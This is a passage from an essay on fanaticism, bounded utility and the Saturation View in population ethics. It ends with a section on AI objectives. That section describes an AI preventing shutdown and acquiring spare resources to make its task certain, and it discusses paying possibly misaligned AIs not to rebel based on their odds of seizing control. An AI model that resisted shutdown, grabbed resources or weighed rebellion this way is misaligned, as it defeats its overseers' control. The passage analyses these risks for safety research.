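2. Suppose utility has no upper bound. For any ε and v there is a V with u(V) greater than u(v)/ε. Then εu(V) is greater than u(v), so fanaticism is true for this agent.

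The bound can come from the agent's attitude to risk or from the value of the world itself, as on the Saturation View.

The agent's choices depend heavily on where the utility curve flattens. Let n be the number of people at the welfare limit, and let u(n) = n/(n + 1). One person for sure then has a utility of 0.5, so the agent prefers this to a 49 per cent chance of a trillion people, which seems far too cautious. With u(n) = n/(n + 1 billion), the agent can prefer a one-in-100-million chance to one person for sure if the prize is large enough. Both functions are bounded, but Kosonen notes that a very high bound can still lead to choices that seem fanatical. The same is true if the bound comes from the finite size of the reachable universe, which limits the number of people.

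### Small steps towards a long shot

Wilkinson defends fanaticism with an argument much like the devil's. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Each further multiplication of the probability by 0.999999 also seems worthwhile if the number of lives rises enough. After about 14 million steps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. If each step is an improvement, and betterness is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

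An agent with bounded utility must refuse one of these steps. Refusing is easy to understand in the devil's case, where extra years eventually add almost nothing to a life. It is harder to defend when the stakes are different people's lives, because the ten-billionth person gains as much from being saved as the first. Still, Wilkinson concedes that some people will find it easier to reject a step than to accept fanaticism.

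Wilkinson thinks we shouldn't trust the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, many wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. That is a good reason for caution about intuitions in particular cases, but people can also fully understand a one-in-a-trillion chance and still refuse to bet a life on it.

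Wilkinson also suggests that fanatical choices pay off eventually if enough agents make them. This needs a great many agents. If all 8 billion people took separate one-in-a-trillion gambles, there would be only a 0.8 per cent chance that even one of them won. (Wilkinson thinks the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, which would be enough.)

### Lives in ancient Egypt

Wilkinson next argues from two changes that seem irrelevant to a choice, multiplying every prize by the same number and adding the same number of lives to every outcome. The table shows how each can reverse the preferences of an agent with u(n) = n/(n + 1).

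| Choice | Utility of the sure option | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 life, or a 60% chance of 9 | 0.500 | 0.540 |
| 100 lives, or a 60% chance of 900 | 0.990 | 0.599 |
| 1 life, or a 30% chance of 9 | 0.500 | 0.270 |
| The same, with 9 other good lives in ancient Egypt | 0.909 | 0.914 |

The first two rows show that the agent takes a gamble with small prizes but refuses it when every prize is a hundred times larger. Wilkinson objects that the unit of value is arbitrary, so multiplying all the values shouldn't affect the ranking. But a hundred lives differ from one life whatever unit we use, and an agent can care about that difference. Wilkinson's opponents could keep their rankings independent of scale by saying that, at some tiny probability, no prize beats even the smallest sure good. They would then have to accept that, somewhere between that probability and certainty,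 there are two almost equal probabilities such that no prize at the lower one, even a trillion lives, beats the slightest benefit at the higher one.

The last two rows are more troubling. The agent can't affect ancient Egypt, yet it should ask a historian before choosing, because nine good lives there would change what it ought to do. The agent could avoid this by counting only the lives it can affect, but Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, holds that we ought to care about how well things turn out, not about the difference we make.

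Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a utility function, u(n) = −2⁻ⁿ, that makes Egypt irrelevant. Adding nine lives to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by 2⁻⁹, which leaves their order the same. The function never exceeds 0, but it has no lower bound, so an agent that uses it avoids fanaticism about gains but is fanatical about losses. If n = −1 represents one life as bad as a good life is good, the agent would accept one such life for certain to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of twenty of them.

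Uncertainty about remote places leads to another argument. It uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose, adapting a case of Kosonen's, that the choice is between one happy life for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 11. A distant planet will have no happy lives in the case where the gamble would win. Otherwise it will have between 1 and 10, each equally likely. The totals are:

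| Happy lives altogether | 1 | Each number from 2 to 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure life plus the planet | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Gamble plus the planet | 9% | 9% | 10% |

The gamble is clearly better here, because it moves one percentage point of probability from 1 life to 11. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives if the planet could have up to a million lives. So anyone who thinks the planet shouldn't affect the choice must prefer the gamble even without the planet. This reasoning applies to every probability above zero, so it leads to fanaticism.

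In that case the planet's fate depends on the same events as the gamble. Wilkinson shows that some kinds of uncertainty can have this effect even when they are unrelated to the gamble. Bounded agents may therefore have to accept many gambles that are unlikely to succeed. Wilkinson cites Tarsney's argument that our actual uncertainty about life elsewhere in the universe makes many gambles with at least a one-in-a-billion chance of success dominant.

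Suppose someone rejects fanaticism but thinks that known facts about the past shouldn't affect a choice. If she is uncertain, in the right way, about how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, stochastic dominance favours the gamble. But she knows that if she spent years on research and learned the answer, she would no longer think the gamble better, whatever the answer was. Wilkinson finds this even more absurd than fanaticism. Agents who maximise the expectation of a bounded utility function never get into this position, according to Russell, but they typically avoid it by letting known facts about the past affect their choices.

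### Bets that lose for certain

Fanatics can get into a similar position. Kosonen imagines a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, doubling with each toss, and a better version that always creates one more life. A fanatic prefers a ticket for the first game to any particular number of lives, since the ticket always offers some chance of vastly more. If she holds a ticket for the better game, then once she learns its result, she will pay $100 to swap it for a fresh ticket for the ordinary game. She can foresee this, so she pays $50 beforehand to rule out the swap, even though she could have kept her ticket for nothing.

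An agent with unbounded utility can also accept an infinite set of bets, each with positive expected value, and be certain to lose overall. The philosopher Vann McGee described such a set in 1999. Here is a simple version, with amounts in units of utility.

| First heads on | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | −4 | +9 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +21 |
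| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22 |
| All bets together | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 1 has an expected value of −1/2 + 3/4 = 1/4, and bet 2 has −4/4 + 9/8 = 1/8. Each later bet is also worth taking on its own. But every win is one unit smaller than the loss on the next bet, so an agent who takes them all ends up one unit worse off no matter when the coin first lands heads. This result requires stakes that grow without limit, which a bounded utility function rules out.

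Fanatics can reply that nobody will ever take infinitely many bets. Any finite number of them would be a good deal, because the last one could win and no loss would follow. The ticket case is harder to dismiss because it involves only two offers, though its game has infinitely many possible prizes. Kosonen thinks it is an open question what we can learn about finite cases from infinite ones like these.

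Russell uses infinite cases to show that some of the principles behind fanaticism conflict. Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument assumes that if one option isn't better than another given any possible answer to a question, it isn't better before we know the answer. The fanatic with the ticket violates this principle because she prefers the better game before the coin lands, but prefers a ticket for the ordinary game whatever the better game's result. So if the principle and stochastic dominance are both true, fanaticism is false, and Wilkinson's premises can't all be true.

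The assumption about distant planets has a similar problem. Let W be the ordinary game. Games X and Y use the same coin plus one bonus coin.

| | Bonus heads: toss 1, 2, 3 … | Bonus tails: toss 1, 2, 3 … |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 4, 8 … |
| X | 1, 1, 1 … | 3, 7, 15 … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 … | 1, 1, 1 … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 … | 4, 8, 16 … |

X gives a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 7, while W gives the same chances of 2, 4 and 8. So W is better than X and, for the same reason, better than Y. If what happens elsewhere never matters, W here and W on a distant planet must be better than X here and Y there. But both pairs create the same number of lives however the coins land.

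Fanatics can restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many possible results, which is enough for the argument about the planet. They can also restrict it to cases where the distant events are independent of the choice. These versions are consistent with stochastic dominance, and they support fanaticism. Russell isn't convinced, because the obvious reason to believe a restricted version, that what we can't affect shouldn't matter, supports the unrestricted principle too. He doesn't settle whether fanaticism is true, but his results weaken Wilkinson's case, since the principles that a bounded agent violates can't hold in general anyway.

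### Worse for everyone

Bounding utility creates a further problem for total utilitarians. Suppose a fair coin decides how well off Ann and Ben will be.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 100, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben 100 |
| Option B | Ann 101, Ben 101 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |

Each of them has a half chance of 100 under A and a half chance of 101 under B, so B is the better prospect for both. But an agent with the utility function V/(V + 100), where V is total welfare, prefers A. A has an expected utility of 0.5, because the total is always 100. B has an expected utility of 0.33, because the total is equally likely to be 202 or 0.

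This violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it is a better prospect for some people and worse for nobody. Kosonen shows in a talk that if total welfare has no limit, any bounded utility function conflicts with this principle. Such a function can't keep rising in proportion to total welfare, and wherever it bends, the agent can prefer an option that is a worse prospect for some people and better for nobody.

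Capping each person's welfare doesn't help here either. Ann and Ben would both choose B, and it seems odd for an agent concerned only with people's welfare to overrule them, even though A guarantees somebody a good life.

### Small changes in probability

Few real choices are between a sure good and a tiny chance of a vast one. A voter or donor usually slightly changes the probability of an outcome that could easily happen anyway. Tarsney therefore asks whether an agent could always prefer some sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however much better the good one is. Such an agent's preferences would form a cycle.

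To see why, suppose there are four equally likely states, and the agent always prefers to improve the outcome in every state by one step, even if the outcome in one state then gets much worse. Each number below is how many steps an outcome is above some starting point.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P₁ | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P₂ | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
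| P₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P₄ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent prefers P₁ to P₀, P₂ to P₁, P₃ to P₂ and P₄ to P₃. But P₄ is worse than P₀ in every state, so it must also prefer P₀ to P₄, which makes its preferences cyclic. If it ignored only probability shifts of one in a million or less, its preferences could still form a cycle, but this would take a million states.

An agent that maximises expected utility can't have circular preferences. So if there is no best outcome and the agent always prefers better outcomes, it must sometimes prefer a tiny shift in probability to a sure improvement, even if its utility function is bounded. In Tarsney's illustration, the agent must choose between saving a life and slightly reducing an already small risk of human extinction. If humanity survives, the future will probably be so good that utility is close to its bound, and saving one more life would add almost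 nothing to it.

Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of u(n) = n/(n + 10¹⁰), where n is the number of good lives there will ever be. With extinction n would be 10¹⁰, and with survival it would be 10¹⁶. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the agent would rather reduce it by one in a trillion than save a life for certain. If the risk is only one in a million, the agent would prefer even a reduction of just over one in 20 quadrillion to saving the life. An agent that maximised the expected number of lives would require about twice that reduction, so in this case the bounded agent gives more weight to a tiny change in probability than the unbounded one does.

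An agent could avoid this by treating all outcomes above some level, perhaps a trillion long and happy lives, as equally good when it chooses. Tarsney finds that implausible because the agent would then have no reason to prefer a better world to a worse one above that level. He recommends leaving some long shots and sure improvements unranked against each other. The agent could then decline many long shots, but it would have to stop before its successive choices completed the cycle.

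### Ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers would leave utility unbounded and ignore very small probabilities. A fixed threshold doesn't work, because an agent that ignores any result less likely than one in 100,000 would ignore every possible result of a fair lottery with a million tickets. A better version ignores only the very best and very worst results of each option, up to a small total probability. But as Tarsney notes, this makes no difference when someone can very slightly reduce a 50 per cent risk of extinction, since extinction and survival are both too likely to be ignored. A rule that ignores small differences in probability would cover this case, but it leads to circular preferences. Small risks can also add up. If an agent takes a one-in-a-million risk of disaster a million times, ignoring it each time, it has a 63 per cent chance of disaster overall. Bounded utility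 avoids this mistake because it limits how much the disaster counts but still gives every risk its full probability.

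## Can the value of a whole world be bounded?

An agent with a bounded utility function can still believe that the world could get better without end. But the value of the world itself may also have a limit.

A limit on the value of a world is independent of any limit on a person's welfare. Even if each person's welfare is capped, total welfare can grow forever as more people are added. The same is true of the total in asymptotic prioritarianism, which caps how much each person counts. Conversely, a person's welfare could rise without limit while the value of the world levelled off. This can happen on the Saturation View, on which the value of an experience depends partly on how many similar experiences exist. The philosopher William MacAskill developed this view with Christian Tarsney and published it in a draft, *The Saturation View* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought.

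### The monoculture problem

Suppose a world called Variety contains a poet, a climber and a carpenter, who lead very different lives at welfare levels of 10, 9 and 8. Another world, Homogeneity, contains three exact copies of the poet, each at 10. MacAskill thinks that when the numbers are vast and all the lives are excellent, a world like Variety is better. But two widely accepted principles, Pareto and Anonymity, together imply that Homogeneity is better. Under Pareto, one world is better than another if both contain the same individuals, at least one of them is better off and nobody is worse off. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each welfare level.

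1. Raise the climber and the carpenter to 10 while they go on climbing and making furniture. By Pareto, this improves on Variety.
2. The improved world and Homogeneity both contain three individuals at 10. By Anonymity, they are equally good.
3. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

Digital minds could make this a practical question. A civilisation could search for the mind that produces the most welfare from given resources and then copy it as many times as physics allows. On nearly every existing theory of population ethics, the result would be better than any more varied use of the same resources. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

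He argues for the value of variety partly from choices within a life. Given an extremely long life, most people would presumably prefer many different wonderful experiences to endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. A commenter on the forum version of *The Saturation View* replies that people can't really imagine never being bored, so they count variety twice, once in the welfare levels and again in the value of the world.

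The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's better. *The Reified Referent*, a later critique, also denies that a change can improve a world if no individual gains from it. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill answers that people who value art or nature for its own sake must reject Pareto too. He also returns to the single life, where variety likewise leaves some moments worse than they could have been but makes the life as a whole richer. The first answer seems right, though it will only reassure people who already accept such values. The second is weaker, because a varied life is good for the person who lives it, and a varied universe has no such person. MacAskill suggests that, morally, we may all be living one life, but few people who accept Pareto will agree.

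### Lighting the landscape

The view treats the possible types of experience as points in a landscape, with similar types close together. A type covers such things as an experience's mood, complexity and content, but not its level of welfare. Each experience adds intensity at its own point and, more weakly, at points nearby. The positive intensity at a point s is:

I⁺(s) = u₁κ(d₁/R₁) + u₂κ(d₂/R₂) + …

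Here u₁ is the welfare of the first positive experience, d₁ is its distance from s, and R₁ is how far its effect reaches. The function κ equals 1 when d₁ is 0 and falls to 0 when d₁ reaches R₁. Negative experiences produce a separate intensity, I⁻, in the same way.

A saturation function φ then turns intensity into illumination. It rises from 0, gets flatter, and never exceeds 1. The value of the world is positive illumination minus negative illumination, added up over the whole landscape:

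V = ∫ C(s)φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s)φ(I⁻(s)) ds

C(s) is the most that point s can contribute. The total of C over the landscape must be finite. Otherwise, a world could improve without bound by adding new types, even though each region's contribution is limited.

MacAskill illustrates this with a landscape of cells in a three-by-three grid, where each cell has a cap of 1 and φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Experiences that are barely good or barely bad belong to the central cell and affect only that cell. Any other experience spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all the cells touching it, including diagonally, so an experience in a corner affects four cells and one in the middle of an edge affects six.

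| Type | Position | Total welfare | Cells reached | Intensity in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (two experiences) | Corner | 3 + 5 = 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Purple | Edge, next to red | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Turquoise | Another corner | −4 | 4 | 1 (negative) |

Purple reaches all four of the red experiences' cells, so those cells have a positive intensity of 3 and an illumination of 0.75. Purple's other two cells have an intensity of 1 and an illumination of 0.5. The positive side comes to 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, and the negative side to 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the world's value is 4 − 2 = 2. A total utilitarian would put it at 3 + 5 + 6 − 4 = 10.

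A world that contains only copies of one corner type always has a value below 4, however many copies there are. With copies of one edge type, the limit is 6. A varied world can come as close as we like to 9. Extra copies still add value, and MacAskill would have each new one count for almost as much as the first until there are a great many.

A world of barely good experiences can light only the central cell, so it is worth less than 1 however many it contains. This is how the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill argues that some experiences, such as creative insight and a sense of the sublime, don't come in barely good versions. Another forum commenter finds it just as plausible that barely good lives could be more diverse than excellent ones, and calls the restriction to the central cell an ad hoc patch. MacAskill admits that one can choose the shape of the landscape to fit considered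 moral judgements, and Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the view for this. If we draw the landscape to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the fact that it does so is not much evidence that we have drawn it correctly.

What to place on the landscape is also a problem. If it contains experiences, as MacAskill prefers, then a vast number of lives full of joy and almost as much suffering could still be better than a smaller number of excellent lives. He doesn't find this version of the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant.

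### Long shots and infinite worlds

A bound on the value of worlds blocks fanaticism the same way a bound on utility does. On the nine-cell grid, where no world can be worth more than 9, a guaranteed world worth 4.5 beats every gamble that has less than an even chance of success and yields nothing otherwise. That threshold is very cautious, but it comes from using such a small grid. MacAskill thinks a realistic landscape would need at least trillions of trillions of cells. A guaranteed world worth a billionth of the limit could then lose to a gamble whose chance of success is only slightly better than one in a billion.

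The view also gives the agent a reason to refuse one of the small steps that lead to fanaticism, once the only way to get ten times as much welfare would be to add near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance. This helps with the worry that the ten-billionth person gains as much from being alive as the first did, because that person's life can be just as good for them while adding less to the value of the world.

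The bound also gives infinite worlds finite values. Infinitely many red experiences fully light four cells and are worth 4. Adding one experience with a welfare of 4 in the opposite corner doesn't change the central cell, which was already fully lit, but it raises three dark cells to 0.5 each, so the value rises to 5.5. A total utilitarian would have to say that both worlds contain infinite welfare and that the addition made no difference.

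However, adding another red experience makes no difference. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every type of experience may already exist infinitely often, and then nothing anyone does could change the universe's value. MacAskill concedes that we may live in such a universe. One response is to accept this result. The other, which he leans towards, is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. An extra good experience would then always add an infinitesimal amount of value.

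Some comparisons between hyperreal numbers depend on an arbitrary choice made in constructing the numbers. MacAskill replies that on his view this arbitrariness affects only ties between worlds with the same ordinary value. That is an advantage over adding up welfare in hyperreal numbers. But in an already saturated universe, all our choices would be between worlds that tie in this way.

### Why a ceiling and not a logarithm?

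A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why illumination should have an upper limit, when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns. A logarithmic curve, like the one in Fechner's law for sensation, has no upper limit.

In the nine-cell grid, MacAskill considers a world with 10⁴⁹ experiences of each of the eight outer types, all with a welfare of 10. With the bounded function φ(x) = x/(x + 1), this world is worth almost 9, and no number of barely good experiences can match it. With the unbounded function φ(x) = log₁₀(1 + x), it is worth about 449. The central cell alone exceeds that value when its intensity reaches 10⁴⁵⁰, which takes 10⁴⁵³ experiences with a welfare of 0.001 each. The unbounded function therefore brings back both the Repugnant Conclusion and fanaticism.

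MacAskill's published replies don't address the logarithm, but the draft gives two grounds for a ceiling. One is that there is only so much "evaluative terrain" to illuminate. The other is a judgement that some excellent and varied worlds are better than any number of copies of a single experience, even a very good one. A logarithm conflicts with that judgement, because enough copies would eventually be better than any such world, but it is compatible with the weaker judgement that we should spread fixed resources over many types. People troubled only by the monoculture problem therefore have no reason to accept a ceiling.

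### Similar lives far away

On the Saturation View, the value of what we do can depend on distant lives we can't affect. Suppose we can create either a red experience with a welfare of 8 or one in the opposite corner with a welfare of 4. The table shows how much value each adds.

| What already exists elsewhere | Red, welfare 8 | Opposite corner, welfare 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.67 | 2.00 |
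| One red experience, welfare 8 | 0.53 | 1.58 |

We should create the red experience in an otherwise empty universe, but not if another galaxy already contains one. We cannot know what most distant galaxies contain.

MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety must accept some dependence of this kind, since variety depends on how lives compare with each other. He also argues that the dependence would be small, because in a realistic landscape each experience would light only a tiny area, and the values of worlds that light different areas add up. Lives in ancient Egypt would then matter to our choices only if we were about to create very similar ones. If perfect copies of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, he thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new.

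His other suggestion is a saturation function that stays almost straight for longer, such as x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10).

| Intensity | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/(1 + x) | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10) | 0.25 | 0.49995 | 0.93 | 0.9999 |

With the second function, copies count almost fully until a region is more than halfway to its limit. If that takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies, the view matches total utilitarianism in ordinary cases. This makes the problem rare, but it doesn't help in the enormous populations that the view is meant to handle better than its rivals. Another newsletter reader objects that one person's first taste of a new sweet could do more good than lives of bliss for any number of people, if bliss of that kind had already saturated its region.

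Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that any bound on value has strange results of this kind. In a version of their example, a world with n good lives has value n/(n + 1), and a distant galaxy is equally likely to contain 999 good lives or none. We can choose between two options. The first has an overall probability of 0.001 of creating 999 good lives here, and works only if the galaxy is empty. The second creates a million good lives here whenever the galaxy is full. The second option offers about a thousand times as many lives at 500 times the probability. Yet it adds only about 0.0005 to expected value, compared with about 0.001 for the first, because the world's value is already close to its limit of 1 when the galaxy is full.

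### How much difference can humanity make?

If distant lives count towards the bound, humanity's contribution is probably a tiny part of the total. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss what follows in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), where they ask how hard it would be to reach a "mostly-great" future, one at least half as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve.

A bounded curve is nearly straight over any short enough stretch. Suppose a world with n units of good is worth n/(n + 10³⁰), that the rest of the universe already contains 10³⁰ units, and that humanity could add one unit for each of the roughly 10²² stars it might reach. Using all of these stars well would then add 1.999999995 times as much value as using half of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a bound on the value of the universe has nearly the same practical implications as having no bound. Humanity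 would have to use at least about half of the resources it could reach, and use them extremely well, to get a mostly-great future. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show more generally that many theories which don't simply add up welfare converge with theories that do when the background population is large enough.

Such a bound therefore does little in practice to stop an agent from taking long shots. Given a choice between using 10¹² stars well for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of using all 10²², the agent should take the gamble, which adds about ten times as much expected value. Fanaticism is still false for this agent, but this would only show with prizes larger than any it could obtain. The Saturation View differs somewhat, because humanity could still get close to the limit in regions of the landscape where nobody else has created value.

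Alternatively, the bound could apply only to the difference that humanity makes. What happens in other galaxies would then be irrelevant, and humanity could get close to the bound if it were low enough. But this view conflicts with stochastic dominance, because it could favour the sure life in the earlier case of the distant planet.

### Subtracting bads before or after the bound

A bounded view of the difference humanity makes also has to combine goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as suffering. We can apply the bound to the goods and the bads separately and then add the results, or we can subtract the bads from the goods and apply the bound to what is left. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of goods and 1 of bads to one that has 5 units of goods and no bads. For illustration, let v(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which stays between −1 and 1.

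| | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods |
|---|---|---|
| Separately: v(goods) + v(−bads) | 0.909 − 0.5 = 0.409 | 0.833 |
| Jointly: v(goods − bads) | v(9) = 0.9 | 0.833 |

On the separate view, the future with no bads is better, because the extra five goods add 0.076 while the one bad subtracts 0.5. On the joint view, the larger future is better.

Separate aggregation, which totals and bounds goods and bads separately, makes even a very small proportion of bads disastrous. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people around our Sun, which many people would consider mostly great. Suppose one star's worth of goods has a value of 0.5, where the upper limit is 1. If the view treats goods and bads alike, one star's worth of bads has a value of −0.5. If humanity then fills all 10²² stars with wonderful lives but uses one part in 10²² of its resources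 for bads, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads −0.5. The total is just under 0.5, so the future falls just short of being mostly great.

This result depends on a bound so low that a single star system can reach half of it. The Saturation View also adds goods and bads separately, but on a huge landscape the suffering in one star system would probably cover only a small area.

Joint aggregation avoids the problem, since the one bad star barely changes the balance. But it has another, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale-tipping. Suppose that a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel at least a million galaxies of flourishing. The balance is zero, so this future is as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises the balance to 1 and the value to 0.5. The future is now mostly great, although it still contains a million galaxies of suffering. It seems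 strange that one star could matter so much, as Moorhouse and MacAskill say.

### Why a floor is harder to accept than a ceiling

Extra suffering counts for almost nothing near a lower limit, just as extra happiness does near an upper limit. With the same function v and separate aggregation, a world with 999 units of suffering and no goods is worth −0.999. Adding a million more units lowers this by only 0.000999. Two thousandths of a unit of goods would more than make up for it, so an agent should add the million units if that were the only way to get those goods. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and thinks the difficulty of handling very bad worlds is the strongest argument against the Saturation View.

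Subtracting bads from goods before applying the bound doesn't help. Suppose a world's total is −999, which the bound converts to −0.999. A coin toss that would either cancel all the suffering or multiply it by a trillion has an expected value of about −0.5, so the agent would prefer the toss.

An upper bound seems easier to accept than a lower one, because an agent near an upper bound merely has little reason to create more happiness, whereas an agent near a lower bound has little reason not to cause more agony. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of lower bounds, since extra years of a bad life don't seem to get any less bad. People who are never created don't miss their happiness, while the victims of extra suffering exist and feel all of it. This difference remains even if happiness doesn't get any less good for the people who have it.

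A theory could bound value above and not below, but it would then be fanatical about losses. MacAskill describes an agent who would choose a certain billion galaxies of suffering over a billion billion galaxies of bliss that came with a minuscule chance of a vast enough number of lives barely worse than nothing.

He also argues that every theory with a floor that maximises expected value has a version of the problem that extra suffering barely counts once there is enough of it. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty and that it already contains enormous suffering. You can do nothing, or you can press a button that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. These theories imply that you should press the button if the existing suffering in the second case is great enough. The example shows that rival theories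 with a floor share the problem, but it doesn't make the result more acceptable.

A LessWrong commenter on *The Saturation View* worries that the view makes factory farming seem less bad, since so many animals there suffer in similar ways. MacAskill could reply that if saturation begins only at astronomical numbers, real suffering is nowhere near the floor on how bad a world can be. But a very deep floor brings back many of the problems of having no floor. If bads counted almost fully up to 10³⁰ units while goods could never add more than 1 unit in total, a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of 10²⁵ units of suffering would outweigh the best possible world.

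## How does an AI behave with a bounded or an unbounded objective?

Designers who want to bound an AI's objective can give it a utility function such as:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−w/k)

Here w is the amount of whatever the AI promotes, such as people's total welfare, and k determines how quickly utility levels off towards 1. The curve has the same shape as the human's in the utility monster examples, so utility is 0.63 when w equals k.

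Suppose the AI can choose between k for certain and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000k, with nothing otherwise. With a linear objective, u(w) = w, the gamble has an expected utility of 10k and the sure option has a utility of k, so the AI takes the gamble. With the bounded function, the sure option has a utility of 0.63 and the gamble has an expected utility of at most 0.01, however big the prize, so the AI takes the sure option.

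### When expected utility doesn't exist

An unbounded objective can do worse than favour long shots. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) proves that an idealised agent may have no finite expected utilities to compare. At each step this agent takes an action and receives a perception, such as a camera image. An environment is a rule that determines each perception from the agent's actions so far. The theorem assumes that:

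1. The agent gives some probability above zero to every environment that a computer program could produce, and a program can calculate a minimum for each of these probabilities.
2. Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
3. Utility has no upper bound, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee more than any chosen level of it.

The expected utility of every plan is then either infinite or undefined.

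The proof relies on short programs that produce enormous numbers. In some programming languages, nine to the power of nine to the power of nine takes seven characters to write, and the result has about 370 million digits. Some program reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then shows it perceptions with at least that much utility, whatever the agent does. If this program is 1,000 bits long and each bit halves its probability, that probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹. Multiplying the utility by this probability still leaves a number with about 370 million digits.

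A single such program would make expected utility very large but still finite. To show that expected utility has no finite value, de Blanc considers the largest number that any of the first n programs produces before it stops. For any function a computer can calculate, this number exceeds the function's value at infinitely many n. The programs' probabilities have computable lower bounds, so they can't shrink fast enough to compensate, and the expected-utility sum has infinitely many terms of at least 1. Unlike a St Petersburg player, who can decline the game, this agent faces the problem with every plan, including doing nothing.

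De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be to bound utility. Another is to consider fewer environments. The theorem also doesn't cover an AI that cares about how people fare and not only about what it perceives. De Blanc calls the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions perhaps the most questionable one, since it is like caring about the sight of one's family instead of the family. Dropping that assumption doesn't guarantee a finite answer, though. A physical limit on welfare doesn't guarantee one either, because the AI also gives some probability to worlds with different physics.

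Real AIs weigh only some of the computable environments. A planner with a finite list of scenarios, each with a finite value, always gets an answer. But if its objective is unbounded, the answer can depend on which far-fetched scenarios are on the list. Adding one with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and a value of 10³⁰ raises a plan's expected value by 10 billion. If utility stays between 0 and 1, adding the same scenario changes the expected value by at most 10⁻²⁰, so designers can safely leave it out.

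Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI might rewrite its own utility function to make itself immune to Pascal's mugging. That could deter muggers who can see the change, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to ignore long shots that involve no mugger.

### Certainty and control

A bound on utility limits how much an agent will risk for a larger gain, but not how many resources it will use to make a gain more certain. Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if it completes a task and 0 if it doesn't, and its chance of success is already 99.9 per cent. It could reach 99.99 per cent by buying thousands of spare computers, checking its work a million times and preventing anyone from switching it off. This would add only 0.0009 to its expected utility, but if nothing else affects its utility, the AI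 has no reason not to do it. If each unit of resources it used reduced its utility by 0.000001, it would use at most 900 units for the improvement.

The smooth curve has the same problem. Utility rises from 0.999 at an amount of 6.9k to 0.9999 at 9.2k, so an agent with no other use for its resources keeps trying to increase the amount.

Certainty also matters for a proposal to use bounded utility as a safeguard. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) suggests training AIs to have roughly the function above over their own wealth, with a k of $100 as the running example. People could then pay such an AI not to rebel if it turned out to have goals its developers never intended. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe, and that people are 51 per cent likely to keep a promise to pay. An offer of about $394 is then enough, because both prizes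 have a utility close to 1 and the AI mostly compares the two probabilities.

If the AI instead thought rebellion had a 60 per cent chance of success, no payment would be enough at that level of trust. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the method fails with AIs powerful enough to be almost certain of winning. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, who could help people align their successors. This seems reasonable, but the safety depends on the AI's doubts about winning as much as on the bound.

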